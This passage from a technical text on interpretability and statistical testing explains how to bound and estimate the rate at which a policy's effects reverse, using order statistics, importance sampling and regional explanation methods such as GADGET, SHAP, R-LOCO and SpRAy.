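Counting exceptions gives a narrow miss the same weight as a complete reversal, so the analyst can also measure how wrong the explanation is for each decision. Under the robot's claim, the effect is at least 1, so the error could be the shortfall, 1 minus the measured effect. In a reversal, the effect is −2, so the error is 3.

The aim is to find a value that nearly all of these errors stay below. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a bound of this kind, which they needed in order to measure how far proposed circuits stray from the full network's behaviour. Let $x_p$ be the true $p$-th percentile of the error, with $p$ written as a fraction. The analyst sorts the errors of $n$ independent decisions from smallest to largest and takes the $k$-th, where

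$$k = \lceil (p+\varepsilon)n \rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up, and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. This value is an order statistic, which is a value identified by its rank in a sample.

The $k$-th smallest error falls below $x_p$ only if at least $k$ of the sampled errors do. Each one does so with probability $p$, so the number that do, $Y$, follows a binomial distribution. The $k$-th smallest error is therefore a valid upper bound with probability

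$$\Pr(Y \le k-1) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

If many decisions have exactly the same error, as they do for the toy robot, the probability is at least this high. The formula doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tabulate the sample sizes, and the rule for $k$ determines which error serves as the bound:

| Percentile | Confidence | Margin $\varepsilon$ | Decisions needed | Error that serves as the bound |
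|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 | largest |
| 95th | 95% | 0.01 | 1,282 | 52nd largest |
| 95th | 99% | 0.01 | 2,437 | 98th largest |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 | 6th largest |
| 99th | 99% | 0.005 | 1,736 | 9th largest |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 | 16th largest |

The 59 is the same number as before because the largest error exceeds the 95th percentile exactly when the sample includes at least one decision from the worst 5%. The 1,049 also matches an earlier number, because the sixth-largest error is within a given threshold exactly when at most five errors exceed it. The percentile bound and the plan that allows five exceptions are therefore the same test.

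The largest of 299 errors also gives an upper bound on the 99th percentile at 95% confidence, but the sixth largest of 1,049 gives a tighter one. The share of the distribution below an order statistic follows a beta distribution, which *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) uses to calculate sample sizes. Under this beta distribution, the largest of 299 errors is on average at the 99.67th percentile, and the sixth largest of 1,049 is at the 99.43rd. General-purpose inequalities have simpler formulas but need more data. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, would require 59,915 decisions instead of 1,049.

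The idea is much older than research on circuits. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives the same binomial sum and traces the method to a 1941 paper by Wilks. Engineers use the 59-run version in safety analysis, and *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) warns against overinterpreting it. A second set of 59 runs has an even chance of producing a larger maximum than the first. The method also bounds only the 95th percentile, so it does not rule out values beyond a safety limit in the worst 5%.

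In their main experiments, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 altered inputs to make a million pairs. Because the pairs share inputs and so are not independent, they suggest treating the million pairs as 1,000 independent samples, which gives 93.4% confidence for the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005.

### Exceptions too rare to sample

Random sampling becomes impractical at very low rates. Estimating a rate $\mu$ with a relative standard error of $\delta$ takes about $(1-\mu)/(\mu\delta^2)$ independent samples. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in a billion to within 10% would take 100 billion samples.

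Importance sampling gets around this by making the rare situations common and correcting for the change. If $p(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in real use and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered sample, the estimate from $N$ samples is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\Phi(x_i),$$

where $\Phi(x_i)$ is 1 for an exception and 0 otherwise. The ratio $p/q$ is the sample's weight. The estimate is right on average as long as $q$ gives every possible exception some chance of appearing.

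Suppose that the claim about a robot fails only when the road is closed and it is raining hard. Closures affect one decision in 1,000 and heavy rain one in 100, independently, so the exception rate is one in 100,000. The analyst sets the simulator to produce each condition half of the time. Both then occur together in a quarter of the decisions, and each of those has a weight of

$$\frac{0.001}{0.5}\times\frac{0.01}{0.5} = 0.00004.$$

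If 245 of 1,000 independent simulated decisions are exceptions, the estimate is $245 \times 0.00004 / 1{,}000 = 0.0000098$, or just under one in 100,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of such an estimate into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the probability of an exception in the altered sample, and $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the alteration raises the probabilities of different kinds of exception. In the example, $r$ is ¼ and $\chi^2$ is 0 because all the exceptions have the same weight. The relative standard error is therefore $\sqrt{3/1{,}000}$, or 5.5%. Plain sampling would need about 33 million decisions to get the same error.

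The risk comes from the $\chi^2$ term. Suppose that the claim also fails whenever a sensor breaks, which happens in one decision in 100,000, and that the analyst hasn't thought to simulate broken sensors more often than that. A sample of 1,000 simulated decisions will include no broken sensor 99% of the time. The estimate will then be about half the true failure rate, and nothing in the sample will show the error.

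When a sample is a whole episode, its weight is the product of the ratios at every step. Fifty steps with a ratio of only 1.2 each give a weight of about 9,100, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. The analyst also has to decide what to alter. Many policies always take the same action in a given state, so Corso and colleagues describe methods that alter the surroundings, such as a pedestrian's movements or sensor noise.

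In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary to control the agent's surroundings. In a small grid world with moving lava, the agent failed to reach its goal about four times in 1,000. Their estimates settled after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for plain simulation. Because the episodes were longer, the saving in time steps was smaller, at about ninefold.

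In 2024, Wu and Hilton studied this problem in tiny language models with one to four layers. They asked how often a random input would make a particular token, a word or piece of a word, the model's top prediction. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Wu and Hilton then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. Two forms of importance sampling did best. Two other methods extrapolated from the model's internal activity without needing to find any inputs that produced the token, and one of these was barely better than a constant guess.

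Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, because importance sampling depends on finding examples. They imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code that nobody can feasibly trace back to its input. Searching for an input that produces a particular code would fail, but it is easy to estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random.

Yang and colleagues hold the input fixed and estimate how often the model's random choices lead to a rare output. They adjust a copy of the model until the event becomes common, sample from the copy, and weight the samples using the original model's probabilities. They tested 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2. In most of the events, a particular token appeared somewhere in the text. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were within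 a factor of about 15 of the true probability, on average across events. For GPT-2 events between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method used less than 1/800 of the computation of plain sampling, including training the copy.

The advantage disappears when events are more common. For a three-word sequence with a probability of about one in 390, plain sampling took about one-sixtieth of the compute, because training the copy takes so much. For sequences of this kind, the two methods needed equal compute at a probability somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 33,000. An analyst with a tolerance of 1%, or even 0.1%, is probably better off with plain sampling.

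Both teams built their methods to estimate rare outputs, so an analyst who wants to count failures of an explanation first needs a yes-or-no test to serve as $\Phi$. For the robot's claim, a decision within the stated range of gaps is an exception if the longer gap raises the score by less than 1. If the policy chooses at random, the analyst should compare action probabilities, since two randomly chosen actions could differ by chance. The weights also require a known probability for every situation, which a simulator can provide but a log usually can't.

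A yes-or-no test gives a search little guidance while exceptions are still too rare to find. Yang and colleagues therefore steer the sampling with a separate, graded signal and use the test only to identify exceptions. For the robot, the signal could be the shortfall in the effect. It can be rough, though making it too broad wastes samples. It must cover every kind of exception, or the search will underestimate how common they are. If it were based only on road closures, for example, the search could miss reversals caused by a parcel label.

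## Finding the groups of decisions in which an effect reverses

After finding exceptions in a sample, the analyst needs a condition that picks them out, such as "when the marker is −1". This is easy if the analyst already has a likely condition in mind, because they can measure the effect when it holds and when it doesn't. It is harder when the policy has dozens of features and the analyst doesn't know which ones matter.

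### Individual and average effect curves

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows what the policy would have done in one decision if a single feature had taken other values. For feature $j$ in decision $i$, the curve is

$$f_i(z) = f(z,\,x_{i,-j}),$$

where $z$ is the trial value and $x_{i,-j}$ stands for the decision's other features, which keep their recorded values. Testing the robot's claim on one decision meant evaluating two points on this curve. The whole curve is the line $2zc_i$, which has a slope of +2 if the marker is +1 and −2 if it is −1.

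A partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(z,\,x_{i,-j}).$$

For the robot's gap, this is $1.8z$, a straight line that doesn't show the reversals. A plot of the individual curves does show them, because about five lines in every hundred slope the wrong way. The standard deviation of the slopes is 0.87, nearly half their average. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes this loss of information as aggregation bias. It also points out that ICE curves show that effects differ but don't identify the feature responsible.

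Like marginal filling, partial dependence can combine feature values that never occur together. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of this by using only decisions in which the feature already has roughly the value in question:

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(z) = \int_{z_0}^{z} \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\middle|\,x_j = t\right]dt.$$

To compute the curve, the analyst cuts the feature's range into intervals and measures how much the output changes across each interval for the decisions in it. The analyst then averages the changes within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right.

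The robot's gap and marker are independent, so its ALE curve also has a slope of 1.8. But suppose the marker were −1 in the longest 5% of gaps and in no others. Partial dependence would still give $1.8z$, because it would still pair short gaps with a marker of −1. The ALE curve would rise with a slope of 2 through the shorter gaps and then fall with a slope of −2 through the longest 5%, so the reversal would be visible in the average curve itself.

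### The H-statistic

With many features, nobody wants to inspect every plot. The H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu introduced in 2008, summarizes how strongly a feature interacts with all the others:

$$H_j^2 = \frac{\sum_i \bigl[f(x_i) - \mathrm{PD}_j(x_{ij}) - \mathrm{PD}_{-j}(x_{i,-j})\bigr]^2}{\sum_i f(x_i)^2}.$$

Here $\mathrm{PD}_{-j}$ is the output averaged over feature $j$ with the other features held fixed, and all three functions are shifted to have a mean of zero. If feature $j$ doesn't interact with any other feature, the output is the sum of the two partial dependence functions and $H_j^2$ is 0.

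For the robot, $\mathrm{PD}_{-g}$ is zero because the average gap is zero. The bracket is then $2gc - 1.8g$, and its mean square is $4(1 - 0.9^2) = 0.76$. The variance of the score is 4, so $H^2 = 0.19$, the same 19% of the variance that the best straight line in the gap does not explain.

An $H^2$ of 0.19 shows an interaction, but not necessarily a reversal. A second robot could have a marker that is +1 half of the time, with slopes of 2.67 and 0.93 for the two marker values. Its average slope is 1.8, the standard deviation is 0.87 and $H^2$ is 0.19, as before, but both slopes are positive, so a longer gap always makes it more willing to cross. To find reversals, the analyst has to check the signs of the individual slopes.

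The statistic also shrinks when reversals are rare. If a fraction $p$ of the robot's decisions were reversed, $H^2$ would be $4p(1-p)$, or about 0.04 when $p$ is 1%. There is no agreed threshold for a large value. In one of Herbinger and colleagues' simulations, even a feature with no influence on the outcome had values above zero.

### What a SHAP plot shows of a reversal

A SHAP dependence plot has one dot per decision, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its Shapley value on the vertical axis. People often colour the dots by a second feature to look for interactions. In the earlier robot example, the dots for a marker of +1 lie on the line $1.9g$, and those for a marker of −1 lie on $-0.1g$. The second line looks almost flat, so a reader would naturally conclude that the robot ignores the gap when the marker is −1.

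The reason is that Shapley values divide an interaction equally among the features involved. The robot's score splits into an average effect of the gap and an interaction:

$$2gc = 1.8g + 2g(c - 0.9).$$

When the marker is −1, the interaction is $-3.8g$. Half of it, $-1.9g$, goes to the gap, which leaves the gap with $1.8g - 1.9g = -0.1g$. The other half goes to the marker.

| | Marker +1 | Marker −1 |
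|---|---|---|
| ICE curve for the gap | $2g$ | $-2g$ |
| Partial dependence on the gap | $1.8g$ | $1.8g$ |
| Shapley value of the gap | $1.9g$ | $-0.1g$ |
| Shapley value of the marker | $0.1g$ | $-1.9g$ |
| Shapley value of the gap, using only this group as reference data | $2g$ | $-2g$ |

A SHAP plot can therefore understate a reversal, and it understates rare reversals most. If the effect were reversed in a fraction $p$ of decisions, the gap's Shapley value in those decisions would be $-2pg$. The line's slope would be −0.02 if 1% of decisions were reversed and −1 if half were, though the effect would be −2 per unit in both cases. In Herbinger and colleagues' neural-network example, two roughly equal groups have opposite effects, and the Shapley slopes are also half as steep as the partial dependence slopes.

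Recomputing the Shapley values within each group restores the full effect (last row of the table), but this requires knowing the groups.

### Splitting the decisions with GADGET

GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects) is Herbinger and colleagues' method for finding these groups. It divides the decisions into regions defined by simple conditions, such as "marker below 0", so that a feature's individual effects are as similar as possible within each region.

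Let $h_i(z)$ be the local effect of feature $j$ in decision $i$ at the value $z$. This can be an ICE curve shifted to have a mean of zero, the derivative used in ALE, or a Shapley value. The shift matters because two ICE curves with the same shape can sit at different heights for reasons unrelated to feature $j$. For a region $A$, GADGET adds up the squared distances between the individual effects and their regional average $\bar h_A(z)$, over a grid of values:

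$$R_j(A) = \sum_{z}\;\sum_{i \in A}\bigl[h_i(z) - \bar h_A(z)\bigr]^2.$$

Herbinger and colleagues prove that, for all three kinds of local effect, this loss depends only on the feature's interactions. The search then runs as follows:

1. The analyst chooses the features whose effects need explaining and the features that may define regions.
2. For every possible splitting feature and threshold, the program divides the decisions in two and adds up the losses of the two parts.
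3. It keeps the split with the lowest total.
4. It repeats the search inside each new region until a stopping rule applies.

For example, the marker might be +1 in 95 of the robot's decisions and −1 in five, with gap values of −1, 0 and 1 as the grid. At a gap of 1, the curves have heights of 2 and −2 and average 1.8 over the 100 decisions, so the loss is $95 \times 0.2^2 + 5 \times 3.8^2 = 76$. The loss is also 76 at a gap of −1 and zero at a gap of 0, for a total of 152. Splitting on the marker reduces the total to zero, because all the curves in each region are then identical.

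The stopping rules limit the depth of the tree, set a minimum number of decisions per region, and require each split to achieve at least a set fraction of the previous split's improvement. They keep the result readable but can make the program miss rare reversals. In most of their simulations, Herbinger and colleagues required at least 40 observations per region. With that rule, the program could not make the correct split in the example above, and it would need about 800 randomly sampled decisions to do so. A stratified sample with 100 decisions for each marker value avoids this problem.

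The search is also greedy, meaning it takes the best split at each step without looking ahead. Suppose two independent markers are each −1 half the time, and the gap's effect reverses whenever exactly one of them is −1. Splitting on either marker alone would leave the same mixture of slopes on both sides, so a search that scores splits only on the gap's effect would find no improvement and stop.

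GADGET's ability to find the right condition depends partly on which local effect it uses. Herbinger and colleagues simulated an outcome in which one feature's slope switched from −3 to +3 when another feature became positive. They trained a neural network on the data and repeated the experiment 30 times. With correlations of up to 0.7 between the two features, the versions using ALE, Shapley values and partial dependence all split first on the correct feature in every run. At a correlation of 0.9, the ALE version still did so in every run, the Shapley version in 97% of runs and the partial dependence version in 70%.

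Shapley values have a further disadvantage when a reversal depends on several conditions at once, because each feature gets only a third of a three-way interaction and a quarter of a four-way one. In another simulation with nested conditions, GADGET went beyond the first split in about 90% of runs when it used partial dependence or ALE, but in only 10% when it used Shapley values calculated once at the start. Recalculating the Shapley values after each split raised this to 87% but required more computation.

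### The permutation test

Herbinger and colleagues also provide a permutation procedure, PINT, for choosing which features to include in the search. It shuffles the outcomes in the training data, which breaks any link with the features, and trains a new model on the result. It then calculates each feature's loss $R_j$ for that model. Repeating this many times shows how much variation in effects the training method produces from noise alone. The search includes a feature if its loss in the original model exceeds, say, 95% of its losses in the models trained on shuffled data.

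In a simulation with four features, the first two interacted, the third was nearly a copy of the second, and the fourth was irrelevant. PINT correctly excluded the third and fourth features in every run. Without PINT, GADGET also used the third feature to define regions, and sometimes the fourth. Herbinger and colleagues describe PINT as a detection procedure rather than a formal test because its false positive rate can exceed the chosen level when features depend strongly on each other.

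PINT is less suited to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Such a policy has no column of correct outcomes to shuffle, and retraining it a hundred times could take an enormous amount of computation. The analyst could apply PINT to a surrogate model, but the result would then be about the surrogate. PINT also tests whether an interaction is stronger than training on noise would produce, whereas a robot that learned an interaction by accident still acts on it. If two evaluations of the policy show that lengthening the gap lowers the score, the effect reverses in that decision, regardless of how the policy learned the interaction.

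### Bike rentals and recidivism scores

In Herbinger and colleagues' bike-rental example, the effect of the hour reverses between working and non-working days. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict hourly rentals in Washington, D.C., from ten features. PINT selected only the hour and whether it was a working day. GADGET made one split, between working and non-working days, which removed 88% of the variation in the two features' effects. On working days, predicted rentals peak at rush hour and drop in between, while on other days the pattern is the opposite. From the morning rush to midday, a later hour therefore lowers the prediction on a working day and raises it on a day off, and the average curve shows neither pattern properly.

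When GADGET could also split on temperature, it divided working days by temperature and removed a further 15% of the variation in the hour's effect, though temperature's own effects became hardly more uniform. A feature can therefore help define regions even if PINT does not select it, so knowledge of the task is a good reason to add candidate features.

The second example concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a defendant's score for violent reoffending was high or low, using data on 3,373 people. The features were age, number of prior crimes, severity of the charge, ethnicity and gender. GADGET split first on age, at about 32, and then on the number of prior crimes. Splitting the data into these four regions removed 86% of the variation in effects. Predicted risk fell quickly with age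 among people with few prior crimes and slowly among those with more than four.

On average, the model predicted a slightly higher risk for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was small for older people with few prior crimes and for younger people with many, and larger in the other two regions. The effect changes in size but not direction, so this is another case where splitting on variation finds something other than a reversal. Because the average hides these differences, it is a poor basis for judging bias. These results describe a model trained on the COMPAS scores, not COMPAS itself.

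### Effector and FD-Trees

GADGET's loss depends on the number of decisions and grid points, so its raw value is hard to interpret. The software package described in *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) instead reports heterogeneity as the typical distance between an individual effect and the average curve, in the units of the output. It also reports importance, which is the spread of the average curve, and the share of the model's variance that all the curves together reproduce. Gkolemis and colleagues compared the package with nine others in July 2026 and found that none of the nine reported a heterogeneity score.

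For a neural network on the bike data, the hour had an importance of 122 rentals and a heterogeneity of 96. Splitting on working days, and then on temperature or year, reduced the heterogeneity to 55. One curve per feature explained 70.3% of the network's variance, and the accepted splits raised that to 90.2%. Effector keeps a split only if it adds at least 1% to the variance explained. It rejected a separate split of the working-day effect because the split of the hour's effect already covered the same interaction.

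For the robot, the gap would have an importance of 1.8 and a heterogeneity of 0.87. The marker would have the same heterogeneity but an importance of zero, because its average curve is flat. An analyst who looked only at average curves would therefore discard the marker, even though it causes the reversals. Splitting on the marker would raise the variance explained from 81% to 100%. But if the effect reversed in fewer than about one in 400 decisions, the gain would be under 1%, and Effector's default rule would reject the split. Rejecting it may be reasonable for a summary of bike rentals, but not for the robot.

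Different explanation methods often give conflicting answers. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) prove that interactions cause this disagreement among three common methods. For a decision where the robot has a gap of 1 and a marker of −1, partial dependence gives the gap a contribution of 1.8, while its Shapley value is −0.1. A local version of permutation importance, which compares the score with its average after replacing the gap by values from other decisions, gives −2. If the policy had no interactions, all three would agree. Laberge and colleagues therefore recommend reporting them side by side and treating disagreement as a warning sign.

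FD-Trees look for regions in which the policy is close to a sum of separate feature effects. One version minimizes the average squared error of that sum. For the robot, this error is 0.76, which is also the square of Effector's heterogeneity score and the numerator of $H^2$ averaged over decisions. Because the three methods start from the same quantity here, none is better at detecting a rare reversal. FD-Trees are more practical, though, because a single tree serves for all three kinds of explanation, while GADGET needs separate runs for partial dependence and Shapley values.

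In a model predicting whether people earn more than $50,000, the first split separated married from unmarried people. The attribution of age was negative for older married people and positive for older unmarried people. This difference in sign is not in itself a reversal, because each group has its own baseline. The analyst would need to compare the slopes of the two groups' curves to tell whether the effect reverses.

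Both GADGET and FD-Trees can use one set of regions for several features, as GRANITE does. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) argues for a separate tree for each feature, because a shared tree may split one feature's effect by a condition that matters only to another feature. A separate tree is the natural choice for checking a claim about a single feature.

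### R-LOCO and the case against local attributions

Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, object to using local attributions to find what matters in a particular decision. Their main targets are Shapley values and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs at artificial points around the case. Consider a policy that follows one of two rules:

$$f = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0,\\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0,\end{cases}$$

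with all features independent and spread evenly from −1 to 1. If $x_6$ is negative, $x_3$ has no effect on the output. Its Shapley value is nevertheless $x_3/4$, because the calculation includes groups of features without $x_6$, and for those groups it averages over both rules. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is $3x_1/4$. With $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_3 = 0.8$, the irrelevant feature gets 0.20 and the relevant one 0.15.

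Whether this is an error depends on the question, since $x_3$ does matter in half of all situations. But the attributions will mislead someone who wants to know which rule the policy followed.

R-LOCO measures how much worse a model predicts each output without a given feature. This gives every decision a list of importance scores, one per feature. R-LOCO then clusters decisions with similar lists and explains each decision by the average scores of its cluster. It needs only recorded inputs and outputs, so it can be used on logs when nobody can query the policy.

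Over 50 runs with the two-rule policy, R-LOCO ranked the active rule's features highest 97% of the time, compared with 41% for Shapley values and 53% for LIME. On a harder example with interactions inside each rule, R-LOCO scored 67% and the other two methods each scored 44%. These tests define the right answer as the features of the active rule, so they favour a method designed to find them.

R-LOCO has a serious weakness when the same features matter in both groups and only the direction of an effect changes. Amoukou and Brunel give the example $x_2 \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(x_1)$, in which the sign of $x_1$ reverses the effect of $x_2$. The importance scores are squared errors, so they are identical for both signs of $x_1$ and clustering can't separate the two groups. They suggest adding the signed errors to the scores. This doesn't help if $x_2$ is symmetric about zero, because an $x_2$ of 0.5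 in one group gives the same scores as an $x_2$ of −0.5 in the other.

The toy robot has the same form, but its reversals are rare, which helps clustering. The gap's score is $4g^2$ for both marker values, while the marker's score is $0.04g^2$ in ordinary decisions and $14.44g^2$ in reversals. Clustering could therefore separate many of the reversals, though not those with gaps close to average. The resulting explanation would still show the gap as equally important in both groups, and would not show that its effect had changed direction.

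### Clustering attribution maps with SpRAy

GADGET and FD-Trees can describe a group only in terms of features that the analyst supplies. For an image, the features are pixels, and no threshold on a single pixel amounts to a condition such as "there is a caption in the corner". Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, instead looks for patterns in the attributions and leaves a person to work out what they mean. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe four steps:

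1. Compute an attribution map for each image. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it at each layer in proportion to what each unit contributed.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size, which speeds up the analysis and removes some detail.
3. Build a network of similar maps and apply spectral clustering, which finds groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
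4. Use the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from that network to judge how many groups there are, and inspect the groups.

The fourth step works because a network with $k$ completely separate parts has exactly $k$ eigenvalues equal to zero. The parts are rarely completely separate in real data, so the analyst looks for several small eigenvalues followed by a jump.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. For the label "horse", SpRAy found four groups of decisions. In one, the classifier responded to a horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other surroundings. In the remaining two, it responded to a source tag, a line of text in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Removing the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to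 "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence that the classifier relies on the tag than the clusters are, because they measure how its predictions change when the tag is removed or added.

The tag hardly affected a separate neural network, but SpRAy revealed that this network used the padding added around pictures to make them square when recognizing aeroplanes. For aeroplanes, the padding was usually plain blue. Changing it strongly affected the network's predictions. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already looked through attribution maps for all 20 labels without noticing this. Clustering is therefore useful when no candidate condition is known, since nobody would have thought to include the padding as a feature.

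The horse clusters also show that a single strategy can span more than one cluster. The classifier relies on the source tag in two of them, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures, where the tag appears in different places. Herbinger and colleagues similarly object that clustering ICE curves without supervision and looking for an explanation afterwards can produce misleading interpretations.

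Suppose we cluster the robot's decisions by their two Shapley values, written as (gap, marker). An ordinary decision with a gap of +1 is at (1.9, 0.1) and an ordinary one with a gap of −1 is at (−1.9, −0.1), so they are 3.8 apart. A reversal with a gap of +1 is at (−0.1, −1.9), only 2.8 from the first decision. A method that looks for two compact clusters would tend to separate long gaps from short ones and split the reversals between the two clusters. The road-sign vehicle has the opposite problem. Its distance attributions form two clean clusters even though it follows the arrow every time. Clustering a network's internal components carries a similar risk.

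Rare groups are also difficult to find. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to label groups of images for methods that correct a classifier's reliance on irrelevant features. In an easy case, half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white. SpRAy produced two distinct clusters, one for zeros recognized by colour and one for zeros recognized by shape. Across the study, however, they report that SpRAy performs poorly when features are complex or groups are severely imbalanced. They know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling the images by hand.

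Reversed decisions are usually a small minority. If they make up 5% of the total, a clustering method has few examples from which to form a separate cluster, so failing to find one is weak evidence that there isn't one. When the analyst can query the policy and the features have clear meanings, it is better to measure each decision's effect directly and search for conditions that predict its sign. Clustering is more useful for images and other raw inputs, where it can suggest a condition that the analyst can then change.

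### Testing the regions on new decisions

All of these methods search many possible groupings and keep the one that looks best. Some will look good by chance. If an analyst tests 20 independent yes-or-no features unrelated to the exceptions, each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to predict them. Trying every threshold on every feature raises that chance further.

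Better scores on the original sample are only weak evidence that the groups are meaningful. Laberge and colleagues found that even randomly chosen regions consistently reduced the disagreement between explanation methods. The policy's output has less room to vary in a narrower region, so the contributions shrink and so do the differences between them. A fitted tree should therefore be compared with random ones, and theirs did significantly better. A tree can also fit a coincidence in the sample. For example, a battery level below 37% might appear to explain the robot's reversals only because the few reversals in the sample happened late in the day.

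The analyst should therefore find the regions on one sample and test them on another, keeping each episode whole. If decisions from the same delivery end up in both samples, a condition that merely identifies that delivery will pass the test. As with any claim, the analyst should fix the details, here including the regions' boundaries, before looking at the second sample.

For the robot, the search would suggest two new claims: lengthening the gap by one unit raises the score by at least 1 when the marker is +1, and lowers it by at least 1 when the marker is −1. The analyst should test both, because a condition that covers all the reversals may also cover many ordinary decisions. To keep the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate at 1% in each group, the analyst needs to test 299 new, independent decisions with each marker value and find no failures. A random sample would need nearly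 6,000 decisions to include that many with a marker of −1, so stratified sampling is again better. If either claim fails, the analyst needs a third sample to test a revised version.

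## Deciding whether an exception is a second strategy, a spurious sensitivity or an artefact

By now the analyst has a list of exceptions and perhaps a condition that seems to distinguish them. It makes sense to check for artefacts first, because they are common and, if an exception is an artefact, there is no unusual behaviour to explain. Questions about the task come last because no calculation on the policy can answer them.

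| Check | Result | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the effect again | The reversal disappears | Artefact of noise |
| Query the policy instead of a surrogate | The policy shows no reversal | Artefact of the fitted model |
| Use only inputs that can occur | The reversal disappears | Artefact of the method |
| Try the condition on new decisions | It fails to predict exceptions | Real but unexplained |
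| Change the condition and nothing else | The effect does not switch | Real, but the condition is wrong |
| Ask whether the condition bears on the task | No | Spurious sensitivity |
| | Yes | Second strategy |
| Compare outcomes with and without the switch | Better or worse | A good strategy or a bad one |

### Repeating the measurement

A deterministic policy gives the same output for the same input, so repeating the two evaluations of the toy robot would reveal nothing new. Results can be noisy when the analyst estimates a quantity, such as a Shapley value from a sample of feature groups or the behaviour of a randomized policy from simulated runs.

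Suppose that a longer gap helps in all 10,000 decisions tested, and that the test gets the sign wrong 1% of the time. The analyst will find about 100 reversals, all false. If 50 of the decisions really are reversed and the test catches 99% of them, the list of reversals will have about 149 entries, of which only a third are real. Measuring those 149 again with fresh random numbers leaves about 49 real reversals and one false one. The analyst should use only the new measurement, because averaging it with the old one brings back the error that put the decision on the list.

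Repetition only removes errors that vary between runs, and a badly chosen reference value produces the same false result every time. Zhang and colleagues tested integrated gradients on image networks whose weights they had set by hand. The method failed their accuracy test when the reference colour was black, but passed when it was the images' true background, a grey only slightly lighter than black. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values for neural networks, found the pixels that mattered but often gave them the wrong sign. So if DeepSHAP is the only evidence for a reversal, an artefact is the more likely explanation.

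### Correlated features in a surrogate

A surrogate can show a reversal that the policy lacks, especially when its features are correlated. Suppose the robot uses the gap in seconds, and an analyst fits a linear surrogate to its decisions with the gap in seconds and the gap in metres as separate features. If their correlation is 0.95, the standard error of each coefficient is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-0.95^2}} = 3.2$$

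times what it would be without the correlation. In a modest sample, the coefficient for metres can easily come out negative, balanced by an inflated one for seconds. The surrogate will still predict well, but the negative coefficient describes nothing in the robot.

*The Attribution Impossibility* reports this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets, where retraining models changed their importance rankings. In gradient boosting, which builds a model from a long sequence of small decision trees, whichever of two correlated features is used first tends to get most of the credit. In the theoretical version of the model, that feature's importance is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the other's, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is 5.3.

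The proposed check is to fit at least five models with different random seeds and compare two features' importance in each. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference, $s$ its standard deviation and $M$ the number of models, the ranking is unstable when

$$|Z| = \frac{|\bar\Delta|}{s/\sqrt{M}} < 1.96.$$

A simpler check for a suspected reversal is to refit the surrogate on resampled episodes and see whether the coefficient keeps its sign. The policy itself must stay fixed, because retraining produces a different policy, and any difference in its behaviour would be real.

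A coefficient can also be stable but wrong, like the slope of 1.8 that hides the toy robot's reversals. So if the analyst can query the policy, a direct measurement of the effect overrides the surrogate's estimate. A reversal that persists after refitting is still provisional if the analyst has only logs.

### Inputs that cannot occur

Impossible inputs can also cause false reversals. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example of such an input from census data, where marginal filling can combine "never married" with "husband".

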